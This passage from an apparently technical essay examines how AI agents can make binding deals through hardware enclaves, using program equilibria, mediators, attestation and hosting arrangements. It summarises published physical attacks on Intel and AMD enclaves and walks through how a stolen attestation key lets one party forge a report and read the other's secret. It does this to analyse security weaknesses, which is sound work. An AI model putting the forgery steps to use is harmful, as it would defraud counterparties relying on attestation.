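5. When the programs meet, the seller's program reads b from its own copy of A, computes finish(b, A) and compares the result with the measurement in the buyer's attestation. The buyer's program does the same with s.

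This breaks the circle because s and b don't depend on A. Neither program contains the other's final hash, but each can calculate it.

Chen and Zhang built a prototype for SGX. A four-kilobyte segment has room for a group of 85 programs, and a program takes about 22 microseconds to calculate another's measurement. The segment has to load last, so every machine that runs such a program needs a modified loader, although the researchers also outline a version for the standard loader. They expect the method to work on AMD SEV and between different types of hardware, but tested it only on SGX.

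With MAGE, the two programs in the prisoner's dilemma can contain completely different code and still cooperate only with each other. MAGE also limits what an owner gains by reading the other side's code first. If the buyer rewrites his program after reading the seller's, its measurement changes, and the seller's program rejects it until she has inspected the new version. This is still brittle because each program accepts exactly one version of its opponent.

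The connection between the two enclaves also needs care. Attested TLS combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures much of the traffic on the internet. In conference slides, Sardar (2026) reports that he and his colleagues found what they call diversion attacks on such combinations. A new working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is the first there to include formal security analysis in its charter.

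### What a matching hash leaves open

When the hashes match, the seller's program has good evidence that a genuine enclave started with exactly the code and data that the buyer's measurement covers. How much this helps the seller depends on what she knows about that code.

#### Private programs

MAGE assumes that the developers inspect each other's programs. If the buyer's strategy is part of his program, the seller will see it after all. He could instead keep the code private and give the seller only the running value b. The hash check would still work, but a match would prove only that he hadn't switched programs since sharing b.

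The buyer can instead publish a simple outer program and load his private instructions into it after it starts. The outer program has to keep the promise regardless of those instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate with any program that has the right measurement and use the private instructions only against others.

Tian and colleagues handle private programs another way, by having every participant run a copy of the same open-source verifier in an enclave. The copies have the same measurement, so each can check the others' measurements against its own, which avoids the circularity. Each copy's attestation also contains a public key and the hash of a policy that all participants have approved. The policy lists the acceptable hardware versions and the identities of the private programs. Each verifier then checks its owner's private program locally and sends the others a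 signed verdict. In the prototype, the whole procedure took less than a second.

The seller learns from such a verdict that the buyer runs the program named in the policy on hardware that meets the agreed requirements, but not whether the program will keep a promise. The verdict may be enough for companies that pool their data under a contract, but not for an agent whose decision depends on what the other program will do.

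#### Updates

If the buyer fixes a bug in his program, its measurement changes, and the seller's program rejects it until both owners have rebuilt their programs. Chen and Zhang intend this, because a new version may behave differently and the other side should inspect it again. Tian and colleagues object that the whole group then has to develop and release its software centrally, which again requires a party everyone trusts.

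For a single deal between two agents, the strict rule is better, because an opponent who can update his program freely can also update it to break his promise. The objection is stronger when agents deal with each other every week or when there are many of them, since all the others must then rebuild when one agent fixes a bug.

#### Language models

The measurement may not cover a language model. If the program loads the model's weights or instructions after starting, the measurement covers them only if the program checks them against a hash in its own code. If the program sends its questions to a model on someone else's server, the attestation covers only the code that sends them.

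A partial remedy is to attest to the instructions separately. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* describes Alfred, an AI assistant that runs in an enclave. When it starts, Alfred computes a hash of the configuration that governs its behaviour and attaches the hash to every response. Another agent can compare this hash with the one it expects. A mismatch shows that the instructions have changed, but the other agent still has to know what the expected instructions were and whether they suit it.

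Even if the hashes of the code, weights and instructions all match, the seller can't predict what the model will do. She can read Tennenholtz's program and see when it cooperates, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The model's answers also depend on what her own program writes to it. If the weights are public, she could run a copy through a thousand practice negotiations and count how often its actions match its promises. That rate wouldn't be a guarantee, and it might not hold for a conversation unlike the ones she tried.

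Putting the promise in ordinary code is safer. The model can negotiate, while a short program around it takes the binding action and ignores any model output that would break the deal. The seller then needs to understand only that program. This works for promises the owners can state exactly, such as "pay 80 when the goods arrive". A promise to bargain in good faith would still depend on the model.

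### Attestation between AI agents

Some recent work on AI agents uses "attestation" in a looser sense. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes protocols that would let agents from different organisations identify each other. A central registry signs an identity card for every agent. The card links the agent's public key to its developer, code, operator and runtime environment, and caps the agent's permissions. When two agents meet, each signs a fresh random number, and the other checks the signature against the signer's card. Each then gets a temporary token that grants only the permissions that both cards allow and the responding agent's own policy doesn't rule out.

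The exchange can take place in three ways. If both agents are on the same machine, one trusted component can hold both keys and run the whole exchange internally. If they are on different machines, a separate service can relay the messages and issue the tokens while each agent's key stays on its own machine. The agents can also deal with each other directly, which takes longer because each has to consult the registry itself.

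In the first two cases, an intermediary handles attestation, establishing who the agents are and what they may do. It doesn't take in their strategies or compute a price, so the agents still have to make the deal themselves.

The exchange also doesn't prove what code an agent is running. The registry checks the hash of the code when it issues the card, and the later signatures show only that the agent can use the right key. A hardware enclave is the strongest of three options for protecting that key, and an ordinary file with restricted access is the weakest. An agent that kept its key in such a file could change its code after registration and still pass. A program that cooperates only with a particular measurement would therefore need a hardware attestation as well. Even the direct mode relies on the registry, so the agents still need a third party.

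The published InterSAGE protocol also cannot keep a negotiation secret by itself. The two agents derive their shared secret by hashing two random numbers and two signatures that they have just sent each other, so anyone who can read those messages, including the service that relays them, can compute the secret. InterSAGE would need another protocol to encrypt the exchange. Pass and colleagues avoid this problem because x and y never leave the enclaves. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests for later.

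Molt Negotiation, a demonstration of agents making a deal from separate enclaves, won the $10,000 top prize in a contest that EigenCloud held in February 2026 for agents on its enclave platform, EigenCompute. According to EigenCloud, the AI agents negotiate terms and make the payment without human involvement. Each agent's private strategy stays sealed in its enclave, and the agents exchange only offers. The system signs every move. When the agents agree, an escrow on a blockchain releases the money automatically.

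EigenCloud compares the problem with Operation Ill Wind, in which the FBI caught Pentagon officials who had leaked competitors' sealed bids to friendly defence contractors. The comparison fits any host that handles both sides' secrets. But the company describes the project as a proof of concept and reports no security test and no trial between real opponents.

The account is also unclear about whether the design has one enclave or two. It describes the whole system as running inside one enclave, but also describes each agent's strategy as sealed in "its" enclave. If there are two, the agents still seem to react only to each other's offers. The account doesn't describe either agent changing its behaviour according to the other's measurement, as an own-program pair would. If both agents run on EigenCompute, neither owner controls the machine that holds its strategy, which removes much of the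 benefit of separate enclaves.

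## Which agreements each design can sustain

Suppose the hardware is perfect, so that nobody can read an enclave's memory, forge an attestation or stop a machine. Two agents can then reach almost the same agreements with either design, as long as paired enclaves can send each other secrets and random numbers. Two programs that only read each other's code before they act can sustain fewer agreements.

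### Mediated equilibria

A shared enclave that acts for whoever joins is a mediator in Monderer and Tennenholtz's sense. In a *mediated equilibrium*, the mediator's rule makes joining each agent's best choice when all the others join. In the prisoner's dilemma, this works because the mediator defects for an agent that joins alone. If it cooperated for that agent, the other could get 5 by staying out and defecting, so joining would no longer be the other's best choice.

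In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) show that an intermediary with this power to punish can sustain exactly the joint plans, random or not, that give each player on average at least her *floor*, the amount she can guarantee herself when everyone else tries to hurt her. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1, because a defector never gets less. The intermediary can therefore sustain mutual cooperation. It can also sustain a lopsided plan in which the row player defects two-thirds of the time while the column player always cooperates, which gives them average payoffs of 4.33 and 1.

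In some games, neither kind of enclave would help the players, because even the strongest intermediary changes nothing. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that only one plan is possible exactly when, after a rescaling of the payoffs, one outcome has the highest total payoff and each player can guarantee herself her payoff from that outcome by playing her part in it, whatever the others do.

Ivanov and colleagues report two of Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorems. The first is that a mediator that accepts only the message "I join" can sustain every mediated equilibrium that a mediator accepting more messages can. The second is that every symmetric game, meaning one where the players are interchangeable, has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff.

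*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) gives an example with n identical jobs and two machines. On the first machine, each job's cost is 0, or 1 if all n jobs use it. On the second, it is always slightly more than 1. Each job has a lower cost on the first machine whatever the others do, so all n use it and their total cost is n. A mediator can send one random job to the second machine, reducing the total to slightly more than 1. If any job does not join, the mediator puts all the others on the first machine, and the job that stayed out has a cost of at least 1.

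When the players differ, the floor can rule out the best outcome. Davis and colleagues consider two jobs of size 1 and 2.41. The delay on the fast machine equals the total size of its jobs, and the delay on the slow machine is 3.83 times the total size of its jobs. The total delay, weighted by job size, is lowest if the small job takes the slow machine and waits 3.83. But the small job would never wait more than 3.41 on the fast machine, so its owner won't join that agreement. Both jobs end up on the fast machine, with a total weighted delay 21% above the minimum. This is the worst case for two jobs and two machines whose delays grow in proportion to their load. An enclave that also handled money might do better. The large job would wait 1 less if the small one moved, so the large job's owner could pay the small job's owner for the extra wait of 0.41.

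### Program equilibria

Tennenholtz (2004) proves two theorems. The first shows that the prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, using the program that cooperates only with an identical copy of itself. The second extends this result to any finite game played once with payoffs that everyone knows.

1. If the other program has the same text as this one, play this player's part of the agreed plan.
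2. If it doesn't, play the strategy that holds the other player to her floor.

Nobody gains by switching programs if the plan gives each player at least her floor. The theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that meet this condition and that the players can reach by randomising independently of each other. (Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player picks one program for certain, though the program may then choose its action at random.)

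Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under both designs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that it is a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. It is also an equilibrium with a mediator, since an agent gains nothing by joining if the other agent defects without joining.

An agent can join the mediator without predicting the other agent's choice, because joining is never worse than acting alone. This is an advantage over programs that compare texts, where the best choice depends on which text the opponent submits.

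But agents who use a shared enclave must also agree on the text of the joint program, so they have the same problem at an earlier stage. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace where AI agents propose mediators and then vote on which one to use. The agents' instructions say that having the mediator cancel the trade when only one side joins prevents exploitation but may discourage agents from using it.

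A less brittle method than matching text is for a program to look for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate, and to cooperate if it finds one. Two programs that do this cooperate with each other if the permitted length is large enough, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves similar results for many pairs of different programs. To use this method in an own-program pair, each enclave would need the full text of the other's program, because it could not reason about the program from the attested measurement alone. It could check the text against that measurement.

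### Sharing a coin

The restriction to independent randomising matters when the players would like to take turns. Suppose two agents must each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. With a common coin, they can play A on heads and B on tails and average 1.5 each. If each flips its own coin, they match half the time and average 0.75 each.

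If the two agents randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can get is 0.75 each. This is above the game's floor of 2/3, so Tennenholtz's theorem covers the plan that achieves it. But no pair of programs that randomise independently can reach 1.5 each.

This first game needs only the coin, because once both agents have seen heads, neither wants to play B alone. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, give a game that needs both a coin and a commitment. Two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two firms that both enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Entering is always better, so a coin alone would not keep the loser out. Programs that randomise independently do best by entering with probability 5/9, which yields

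10 × (5/9) × (4/9) + 1 × (5/9)² = 25/9,

or about 2.78 each. With a common coin and a commitment to obey it, each firm averages 5.

| Equal payoff for each player | No device | Programs that randomise independently | Common coin with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing A or B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Entering a market | 1 | 2.78 | 5 |

A shared enclave can flip the coin itself. Kalai and colleagues show how two separate devices can flip it jointly. Each player submits an agreed plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the coin. A player who picks her number without seeing the other one can't influence the odds, because the fractional part is uniformly random if either number is. If the plans differ, both devices play their fallbacks, which the players choose to hold each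 other to their floors.

Their theorem states that for any finite two-player game with known payoffs, one set of devices is enough to make every plan that respects both floors an equilibrium, including plans that need a common coin. These are all the plans a mediator could sustain with two players. Using the devices is voluntary.

Kalai and colleagues also explain that Tennenholtz's programs fall short because he considered only players who pick one program with certainty. If the players can choose their programs at random, each can put a random number in its program's text for the other program to read, and this removes the limitation.

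With paired enclaves, it would be simpler to draw the numbers after the programs have started and exchange them over the encrypted channel. Each side can check from the other's code that it draws its number fairly. An owner who dislikes the result might still shut the machine down, but that case falls outside the assumption of perfect hardware.

### Private information

All of these theorems assume that everyone knows the payoffs, but in the sale neither side knows the other's limit. A shared enclave receives both limits and can arrange a trade whenever the buyer's is at least the seller's. Two programs that read only each other's code cannot do this if the limits aren't in the code. They could agree to trade at a fixed price of 80 if both owners' limits allow it, but they would miss a sale between a seller whose limit is 60 and a buyer whose limit is 70.

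The choice of program can itself convey information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a prize is equally likely to be in any of three places. One player starts at the first place and the other at the second, and each learns only whether the prize is where she is. Each gets $1 if both go to the prize, and nothing otherwise. Without communication, each can expect at most $2/3.

Now suppose each player can choose between a "stubborn" program, which stays where it is, and a "flexible" one, which joins the other player's program if that one is stubborn but goes to the third place if both are flexible. A player who sees the prize picks the stubborn program, and a player who doesn't picks the flexible one. They now always find the prize. This example doesn't prove a general theorem, though, and neither player has a reason to mislead the other because they want the same thing.

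Paired enclaves can trade in all the same cases as a shared enclave if they exchange the secrets themselves, because the two programs then have the same information as a shared enclave. A same-program pair exchanges them by design, and an own-program pair can do so once each program has checked the other's code.

### More than two agents

With three or more players, several may have to punish one deviator, and they can punish her more severely if they coordinate. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and a third earns 1 if she correctly guesses whether they will show two heads, two tails or one of each. If the two share a secret random number, they can make all three results equally likely, which limits her expected payoff to 1/3. If they randomise independently, they can only reduce it to 4/9, by each playing heads two-thirds of the time.

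Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's intermediary can coordinate its punishments like this, while Tennenholtz's programs punish independently. So a deal that gives the third player 0.4 could be stable with the intermediary but not with the programs. Paired enclaves can sustain such a deal too if they share random numbers and keep them secret from the player they are punishing.

Programs that run each other work less well in larger groups. Cooper and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and responds to the result. With two players, the chain of simulations eventually stops, because one program cooperates without running the other. With three players, each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, so their expected number grows without limit when ε is small. Even with two players, this method can't sustain every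 outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

Groups may also abandon an agreement together. An equilibrium is *strong* if no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* gives the main results for mediators.

- Every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. "Balanced" means that the total can be divided so that no group could do better on its own.
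- Every symmetric game with n players has a mediated equilibrium that withstands groups of up to k players and gives the highest total, as long as n is divisible by k! (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). If it isn't, such an equilibrium may or may not exist.

For two players and groups of up to two, the second condition always holds, because 2 is divisible by 2! = 2. Two agents in a symmetric game can therefore always find an agreement that they would not both want to leave. With three agents, the condition fails because 3 is not divisible by 2, so an agreement that no pair would want to leave is not guaranteed.

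Tennenholtz's program theorem covers only deviations by a single player. His program for many players checks the others in numerical order and punishes the first whose text differs. If players 1 and 2 deviate together, the rest punish player 1, and player 2 may go unpunished. The programs could instead contain a separate response for every possible group of deviators, as a mediator's rule does. If they also shared secret random numbers, they could sustain the same agreements as a mediator. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of players, which is why Ivanov and colleagues left strong equilibria out of their work on training mediators.

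### Honest reports

Neither design makes an agent report its limit honestly. Under the midpoint rule, every pound that the buyer takes off his reported limit lowers the price by 50p, as long as the sale still goes through. Suppose his true limit is 100, the seller reports honestly, and as far as he knows her limit could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. If he reports r, his expected gain is

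(100r − ¾r²) / 100.

This is 25 if he reports 100, but 33 if he reports 67. With the lower report, he pays a seller at 60 about 63 instead of 80. He also loses the sale to a seller at 70, which would have produced a total gain of 30.

The seller has the same incentive to exaggerate. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, in one equilibrium the buyer reports two-thirds of his limit plus 8.3, and the seller reports two-thirds of hers plus 25. They then trade only if the buyer's true limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. The agents in our example still reach a deal, at 70, but a buyer at 80 and a seller at 60 would miss out on a gain of 20, even though the enclave executed the rule perfectly.

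A fixed price removes the incentive to lie, since neither side's answer can change it, but it also loses sales. The other option is to verify the reports. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes weak mediators, to which players can lie about their private information, from strong ones, which can check it. An enclave can be a strong mediator for facts that somebody else has signed, such as a bank balance, but not for the most a buyer would pay, because nobody else can vouch for that.

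### Control of the final action

A mediator that only gives advice can sustain far fewer agreements than one that acts. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two drivers at an intersection, who can each go fast, go cautiously or stop. A traffic signal sometimes tells one driver to go cautiously and the other to stop. The cautious driver gets a payoff of 6 for obeying but would get 7 for going fast, so she will ignore the signal if it is only advice. If a program that follows the signal controls both cars, the arrangement holds.

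An enclave can control the transfer of digital assets in a sale by holding the keys to them. In the shared design, both agents transfer their assets to keys that the enclave has generated, and the program then releases the assets according to the result. In the paired design, the buyer's enclave can hold the key to his money, and the seller's enclave can hold the key to her goods. In both designs, the enclave must generate the keys itself, because a buyer who made a key and loaded it into his enclave could keep a copy and spend the money elsewhere.

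An enclave can hold a deposit even when it can't control the goods themselves, such as a load of timber. Sun and colleagues suggest that the drivers commit to losing more than 1 if they disobey the signal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains at most 2, so a deposit of more than 2 would be enough to deter defection. But the enclave then needs a trustworthy report of what each agent did, and the agents have to agree on who provides it.

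### Mediators with interests of their own

Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperation between AI agents often assumes an honest central mediator, and that blockchains give reason to doubt this assumption. The operators who decide the order of a blockchain's transactions can see other people's trades before they go through, simulate the results, and insert their own trades just before or after, at the other traders' expense. Similarly, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who has seen every bid can add a fake one just below the highest to raise the price.

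Mediators can also take bribes. At the intersection, each driver's average payoff is about 4.3 if both obey the signal. A driver who bribes the mediator to send her "fast" and the other driver "stop" gets 7. Because the signal is supposed to be random, the other driver can't prove the bribe from a single unlucky draw.

A perfect shared enclave would prevent much of this. Its operator can't see the bids or change the rule, and the program can draw its random numbers inside the enclave. An auctioneer could still enter a fake bid under another name, but he would have to guess how high to make it. Sun and colleagues also describe a way to cheat that would work without any mediator. Two cars could inspect each other's programs and agree to follow the signal, but an owner could modify her car so that it reads "caution" as "fast". A measurement would reveal a change to the program, but not tampering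 with the camera.

The agents also have to choose the rule, and someone has to propose it. In experiments that Sun and colleagues cite, one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. Perfect enclaves of either design would enforce such a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, a plan that gives one player 4.33 and the other 1 is as stable as a plan that gives each player 3.

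## Who runs the machines

Who owns the machine matters a lot, because real enclave hardware resists a host's software much better than it resists physical tampering. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's platform, lists the parties that a user still has to trust, including AMD and whoever physically holds the running machine. When each agent hosts its own enclave, each has to trust its opponent, who holds the other machine.

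### Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that need physical access to a server but little money. *Security Highlight* (2025), from the test-equipment maker Keysight, describes two that work on servers with an older type of memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, needs about $1,000 of equipment and extracts the key that signs an Intel SGX server's attestations. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needs less than $50 of equipment. It lets an attacker read and change the memory of an SGX enclave, and make an AMD SEV-SNP machine attest to a backdoored virtual machine as if it were genuine.

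Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked servers that use current memory for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel rated as fully up to date, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report without running an enclave. They also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running the work on an unprotected graphics processor, by combining forged Intel reports with an Nvidia report from a different computer. As Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack also requires control of the machine's operating system, but a host already has that.

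Both chip makers replied that their products don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel said it would not register WireTap and Battering RAM as official vulnerabilities. It pointed to a memory setting on newer processors that gives some protection against Battering RAM, and advised anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. Intel kept this position in its announcement on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can stop the attack, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said the same about the memory encryption in current processors.

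Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor.

### What one stolen key can do

A theft exposes only one machine's key, but a report forged with that key passes a verifier's usual checks until Intel revokes the key. Keysight calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

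Suppose the buyer and the seller use a same-program pair. The buyer has bought a second-hand server and extracted its key.

1. He chooses a secret number y on his laptop and computes gʸ. He then signs a report that an enclave with the agreed program produced this value.
2. The seller checks the signature and the measurement, and both are correct. Her enclave derives the shared key and encrypts her limit of 60.
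3. The buyer knows y, so he derives the same key and decrypts the 60.
4. He submits 60 as his own limit. The seller's enclave runs the pricing rule correctly and returns 60 instead of 80.

The buyer can repeat this with every seller who accepts Intel attestations, until somebody notices and Intel revokes the key. Pass and colleagues proved that two agents can commit to hidden values with leaky enclaves, but their proof doesn't cover this attack because it assumes the signing key stays secret.

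Agreeing on a neutral host doesn't prevent this trick either. The buyer can tell the seller that the shared enclave runs in a well-known data centre, give her the address of his own machine, and send her a forged report. She is safe only if she can check that the report came from the host they agreed on.

The damage is greater when many enclaves hold the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, gives every validator's enclave the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by attacking a single node, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. Two agents can limit such losses by using fresh keys for each deal.

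### Four hosting arrangements

The table describes each arrangement from the seller's side. If the seller hosts a shared enclave, she and the buyer swap roles. The table leaves out the chip maker, whom all the arrangements rely on, and assumes that the seller knows which machine she is dealing with. If she doesn't, anyone with a stolen key could forge the attestation.

| Arrangement | Who has physical access to her secret | Who could forge the attestation she relies on | What she has to trust |
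|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral party hosts a shared enclave | The host | The host | The host's honesty and its locks |
| Cloud company hosts a shared enclave | The company's staff | The company's staff | The company, its staff and the governments it answers to |
| Buyer hosts a shared enclave | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer not to tamper with the machine |
| Each hosts one half of a same-program pair | Both owners | The buyer | The buyer not to read her number on his machine |
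| Each hosts one half of an own-program pair | Only the seller, unless her program sends the secret out | The buyer | The buyer's machine to run the program it reports |

#### A neutral host

If a neutral host runs the machine, neither owner can touch it, so neither can use the cheap physical attacks without the host's help. The host has physical access to the machine that holds both strategies, and it could falsify the result. A neutral host has no stake in the price, but an owner might still pay it to cheat. A small firm that both sides trust may also guard its machines less well than a large company.

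#### A cloud company

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay whose author works at a company building a blockchain on enclaves, describes the security at Google's data centres, which includes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider with $1,000 of equipment is unlikely to reach a server there, but an employee might. Even so, the essay's author thinks a physical attack would involve enough people to leave traces or produce a whistleblower.

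Governments are harder to rule out as attackers. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The author argues that a cloud company under such an order could capture data as it enters or leaves the enclave, or tamper with the firmware. He also suggests that a government could force a chip maker to hand over the keys of individual processors, but calls this speculative.

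The choice of product matters too. According to the same essay, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves don't encrypt memory, so they don't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. A cloud company also isn't always neutral, as Google's pilot with the outside evaluators showed.

#### One owner as host

If the buyer hosts the shared enclave, he has physical access to the seller's number and she has none to his. He could read it, or make the enclave report a price of 60. If the enclave also holds the keys to the money and the goods, he could take both. The seller has only the attestation to rely on, while the buyer doesn't need one because he installed the program on his own machine.

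If one side has to host, the side with the more valuable secret has the better claim to do it. In the sale of an invention, the seller would host, so the buyer couldn't use a physical attack to copy the invention. The buyer's agent would then inspect the invention inside a machine that the seller can open, so she could read his budget or falsify what his agent sees. But he can lose at most the money he put in, while a stolen invention could cost her far more.

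#### Each owner as host

In a same-program pair, bringing one's own machine can be less safe than using a stranger's. The seller's number is decrypted on both machines, and one of them belongs to the buyer, the person she most wants to hide it from. He would have to corrupt somebody to learn the number from a neutral host, but he can attack a server in his own office for as long as he likes with nobody watching.

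In return, the seller's own machine computes the price she reads, so the buyer can't falsify it. All he can do is choose his input after seeing hers, but in the sale that is enough to take her whole gain.

In an own-program pair, the seller's private instructions can stay on her machine. If the buyer opens up his own server, he learns nothing about them that her messages didn't already reveal. But her program acts on a report from a machine that he can tamper with. In the prisoner's dilemma, he could forge a report that he is running Tennenholtz's program, wait for hers to cooperate, and defect, getting 5 while she gets 0. He could also break a promise without forging anything. If his enclave is supposed to hold the only key to his money, he can extract the key and spend the money elsewhere.

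A physical attack on the buyer's machine exposes the seller's secret in a same-program pair, but in an own-program pair it lets the buyer break his promise.

Chuang and colleagues say existing products have a similar weakness. Chip makers design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use these enclaves to avoid trusting the operator.

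The two owners could instead each rent a machine from a cloud company. Each would still decide when its own enclave starts and stops, but neither would have physical access to the hardware. If they choose different companies, a same-program pair puts both numbers in both data centres, so a leak at either company exposes both. An own-program pair can keep each owner's instructions with the company that owner chose. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, adding operators generally makes a wrong result easier to catch, because one honest operator can spot the difference, but it also gives a shared secret more places to leak from.

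### Proving where a machine stands

Renting from a cloud company reassures the seller only if she can tell that the buyer has done so. An ordinary attestation identifies the code but not the machine's location, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Proof of Cloud*. A buyer could run the agreed program on a server at home and present its attestation as if it came from a data centre.

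Their remedy combines evidence from the chip maker and the cloud company. Many servers contain a separate security chip, called a TPM, which records the software the machine started with and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the keys of the TPMs in its own data centres. For a rented physical server, the check works roughly as follows.

1. The machine starts, and its TPM records the host's software. A signing key becomes usable only if this software is the expected version.
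2. The enclave includes a hash of that key in its own attestation.
3. The verifier asks for both the enclave's attestation and a statement signed with the TPM-backed key, each containing a fresh random number.
4. The verifier checks that the two reports name the same key and agree on the measurements they have in common.

If the buyer relays the TPM request to an honest machine in the cloud, the reports should not match. The version for ordinary cloud virtual machines uses a software TPM that the cloud company runs, so it depends more on the company's honesty.

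Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simpler check that needs no TPM. Every processor has a unique identifier, and the organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing it. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the certificate. This also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, because the chip maker's certificates tie each key to one processor. A key from the buyer's second-hand server would be tied to that server's identifier, which the cloud company never certified. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

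An organisation can also withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker. But the certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issues it. If the buyer's own company certifies a server on its premises, the seller learns nothing new, because she already knew the server belonged to the buyer.

Some chip makers and cloud companies have started to offer similar evidence. AMD lets registered cloud companies use an attestation key that identifies the company. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines, and Sakurai reports that Intel now ships them with its attestation software. Each works only on its maker's processors. Amazon signs its attestations, and Microsoft's identify a machine as part of Microsoft's cloud. When the essay on permissionless TEEs appeared, Google offered nothing equivalent for its ordinary protected virtual machines.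 According to the essay, someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance avoids relying on one company's signature. Several organisations jointly maintain a list of processors and their locations, and people visit the machines as witnesses. According to Sakurai, a new entry needs a majority vote. Such a list would suit two agents who distrust each other's cloud companies, but the visits slow its growth.

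#### The extra trust

All these checks require the agents to trust an additional party. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because they assume the company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by physically attacking a customer. They trust the company not to tamper with the hardware and to certify only genuine TPMs, but they don't rely on its software to keep anything secret. If the link to the TPM fails, the agents still have the protection of an ordinary enclave.

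One reader of the essay on permissionless TEEs asked whether its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the companies are needed for physical custody, which current attestations do not cover. The enclave still protects against an administrator who has only software access, so the agents trust the company with less than they would on an ordinary server. But agents who chose paired enclaves to avoid a common third party may end up relying on two third parties, one for each machine. Identifying the processor also removes the anonymity that the deniability proofs for paired enclaves require.

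### Hardware from several vendors

Another response is to require an attacker to break more than one kind of enclave. Running the same program on an Intel machine and an AMD machine would help catch a false result, but it would put the secret on both machines. *CoVault* (De Viti, Sheff and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting the secret.

To split her limit of 60, the seller picks a random number between 0 and 999, say 837, and sends it to an Intel enclave. She sends 223 to an AMD enclave. The two shares add up to 1,060, whose last three digits give her limit, but either share alone could belong to any limit from 0 to 999. The buyer splits his number in the same way. The enclaves then work out the price using secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that compute on shares without putting them back together. Neither enclave ever holds the seller's limit, so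 reading the memory of one reveals only random-looking data.

CoVault was built for analysing personal data, such as the spread of an epidemic, not for negotiation. Its general design uses n enclave technologies from n vendors and stays secure as long as no more than a set number of them fail. The prototype uses two and stays secure if one fails. The main overhead is communication. One pair of processor cores can fill a connection of several gigabits per second, so De Viti and colleagues put all the machines in one data centre. They estimate that continuous epidemic analysis for a country of 80 million people would need one pair of cores for every 30,000 people, or about 2,700 pairs.

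They argue that different vendors' enclaves remain independent even in the same building. The physical attacks weaken that argument, because TEE.fail affects both Intel and AMD, and a host who can reach both machines may be able to break both with similar equipment. Computing one price requires two agents to exchange far less data than an epidemic study does, so they could place the two enclaves with different companies. An attacker would then need access to two data centres as well as two kinds of hardware.

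For a rule as simple as the midpoint, the agents may not need enclaves. Dörre (2025), in *On (not) Trusting Trusted Hardware*, notes that with multi-party computation each participant has to trust only its own hardware and the cryptography. The buyer and the seller could run such a protocol on two ordinary computers, and neither would have to trust the other's machine. This would probably be too slow for two negotiating language models. Forough and colleagues report that purely cryptographic methods slow computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000, which they consider impractical for large models in conversation.

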